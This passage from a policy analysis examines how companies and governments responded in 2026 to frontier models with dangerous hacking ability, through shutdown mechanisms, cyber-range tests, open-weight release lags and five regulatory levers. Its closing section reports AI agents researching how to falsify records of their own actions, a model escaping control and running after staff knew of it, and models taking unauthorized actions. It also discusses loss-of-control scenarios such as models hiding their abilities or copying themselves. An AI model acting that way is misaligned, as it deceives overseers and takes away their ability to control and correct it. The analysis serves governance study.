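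In September, detection took minutes but enforcement took longer, even though OpenAI controlled every machine involved. By November, it had a central system that could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A government or cloud company that ordered a shutdown would depend on the same kind of mechanism, and would not know whether it worked unless someone had tested it.

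Anthropic acted similarly but less publicly. In August the company said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some work after incidents of its own and had since resumed most of it with new safeguards.

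Companies can reverse pauses like these more easily than a government order, and their competitors remain free to continue. An agreement to slow down together would address the second problem but expose the companies to antitrust claims. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The risk of being sued can therefore discourage joint restraint as well as recklessness.

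### The AI Security Institute's December tests

Astra reached the public despite the delay. The UK AI Security Institute published its results for two versions on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or models can practise attacks safely. Zero Energy imitates a well-secured company network, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

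Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had never succeeded. As recently as April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real company might notice the intrusion and shut the attacker out. But the models did original security research during the tests, so the extra access doesn't explain the whole result. The institute concluded that its findings support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

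By then the models were already in use outside OpenAI. Epoch AI had published capability scores for GPT-6 Astra by 11 November and for GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. OpenAI had suspected as early as August that Astra might be critical, and had put safeguards on the public version. OpenAI describes these as filters that block dangerous use, backed by monitoring. It also has a trusted-access programme for defenders, which Hugging Face joined after the attack.

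The public therefore relies on filters to keep a critical capability from criminals. Filters can fail quickly, as Fable 5's did in June. If someone finds a serious bypass for Astra, OpenAI can change the filters or withdraw the model, because the model is hosted. A licensing authority would have had to decide before release whether that was enough protection, but no American law gave any authority the power to make that decision.

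### How far behind are open weights?

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. The estimate is a year old and covers general ability rather than hacking, so the events of 2026 are a useful check on it.

After its two-week delay, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, also a strong hacking model, between 15 August and 14 September. That was 130 to 160 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of its stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 211 days after the announcement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by Sebastian Raschka, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on a general index of ability in early December.

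These dates give only a rough range, because neither Chinese model exactly matches Mythos Preview and developers often choose the tests that suit them. The 150 days assumed in the earlier hypothetical case falls within this range. The range also depends on whether one counts from when Anthropic first had the model or from when it told the public some weeks later.

| If an equivalent open-weight model appears after | Days left when the June order took effect (day 66) |
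|---|---|
| 90 days | 24 |
| 130 days | 64 |
| 160 days | 94 |
| 211 days | 145 |

The commerce secretary withdrew the order after 18 days, so under any of these assumptions the government used only part of the available time. A lawsuit that takes a year, or an insurance exclusion that takes effect only at annual renewal, would come too late for all four dates.

If the same lag applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, counting from 17 November, people could first download a model with similar hacking ability between late March and mid-June 2027. The lag could change. Chinese developers have fewer chips, which may hold them back as training becomes more expensive, but they can learn from the answers of models that are already public. In August, OpenAI expected that open models would "soon reach comparable capabilities" to those behind the July attack.

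### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its model less dangerous before giving up control of it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent.

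The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and this loss of ability applies to everyone who downloads the model. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous version (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). The reason may be that hacking ability comes mostly from general skill at programming and reasoning, as Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview suggests. If so, a developer can't remove much of it by deleting texts about hacking without also making the model a worse programmer.

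Users can restore some of the missing knowledge through further training, so a well-resourced attacker could probably raise the score above 81 per cent.

Moonshot released the model on 23 October and the weights 12 days later. In between, the company could still have decided to withhold the weights, or the Chinese government could have ordered it to. The US had little leverage over the release, because the White House framework exempts open models and Moonshot has no American military contract to lose. US chip controls may have delayed the model, but nobody outside the company can measure by how much.

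### The five levers by date

The table below gives the first action each lever's holder took against a dangerous hacking capability in 2026. Days run from the announcement of Mythos Preview unless the entry gives another starting point. The June export-control order is listed under licensing because it made access unlawful until Anthropic had a licence, even though it came after release and was based on export law.

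| Lever | First action | Days | What it restricted | What was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, by voluntary review | Executive Order 14409, 2 June | 56 | GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to partners for 13 days | Internal research models; open weights |
| Licensing, by export order | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | 66 (3 after Fable 5's release) | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline for up to 18 days | Other developers' models with similar abilities |
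| Compute access | No known refusal to serve a developer because of hacking ability | – | Nothing new; chip controls dated from 2022 | Models already trained; downloaded weights |
| Procurement | No known exclusion because of hacking ability | – | Nothing; the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about military use | Private customers |
| Liability | California's suit against OpenAI, 16 November | 126 after the July attack ended | Nothing by early December | The harm already done; other developers' testing |
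| Insurance | No known withdrawal of cover because of hacking ability | – | Nothing; general AI exclusions dated from January | Developers that release without cover |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, and OpenAI stopped work within days of discovering the attack. Developers acted faster than governments mainly because they learned of the danger first. Their restraint was voluntary, and a company with less money or fewer scruples might have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

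The empty rows are weak evidence about what procurement, insurance and compute access could do, because none of the three had anything in place that a dangerous discovery could have triggered. No American law required frontier developers to carry insurance, no standing contract clause is known to have required them to report their models' hacking ability, and no group of cloud companies had agreed on when to refuse service.

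The only case in which one of these measures took frontier models offline was unusual, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. A different government, or the same one dealing with a company it liked, might have waited longer or never acted.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen is much harder to test than its ability to hack. Nobody can safely or lawfully check whether the model's instructions produce a working pathogen, so evaluators rely on written questions and laboratory exercises with harmless organisms. Dangerous biological ability is therefore likely to take longer to detect and to be easier to dispute.

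Other differences could make the levers more useful against biological attacks. A criminal with a hacking model can attack the same day, while someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If serious harm is months away, a decision that takes 66 days may come soon enough. Governments can also monitor suppliers of laboratory materials, which gives them another chance to intervene after a model has spread.

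But a delay is worth less if defenders can't do much with it. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in about eight weeks, and a software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to develop and authorise, which was exceptionally fast, and people then had to be willing to take them. Restrictions lasting 13 or 18 days would do very little against a biological threat, and publishing dangerous weights would be a much greater loss.

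Loss of control is harder still to judge from the events of 2026. The July agents had narrow aims, left a large written record and became much less active when their test runs ended. OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control of their systems within days. But the agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and the model that escaped in September kept running for two and a half hours after staff knew about it. All five levers assume that someone can recognise a dangerous model and that it will stop when its operator switches it off. A more capable model that could hide its abilities, or copy itself to computers its developer does not control, would undermine both assumptions before anyone had decided whether to release it.
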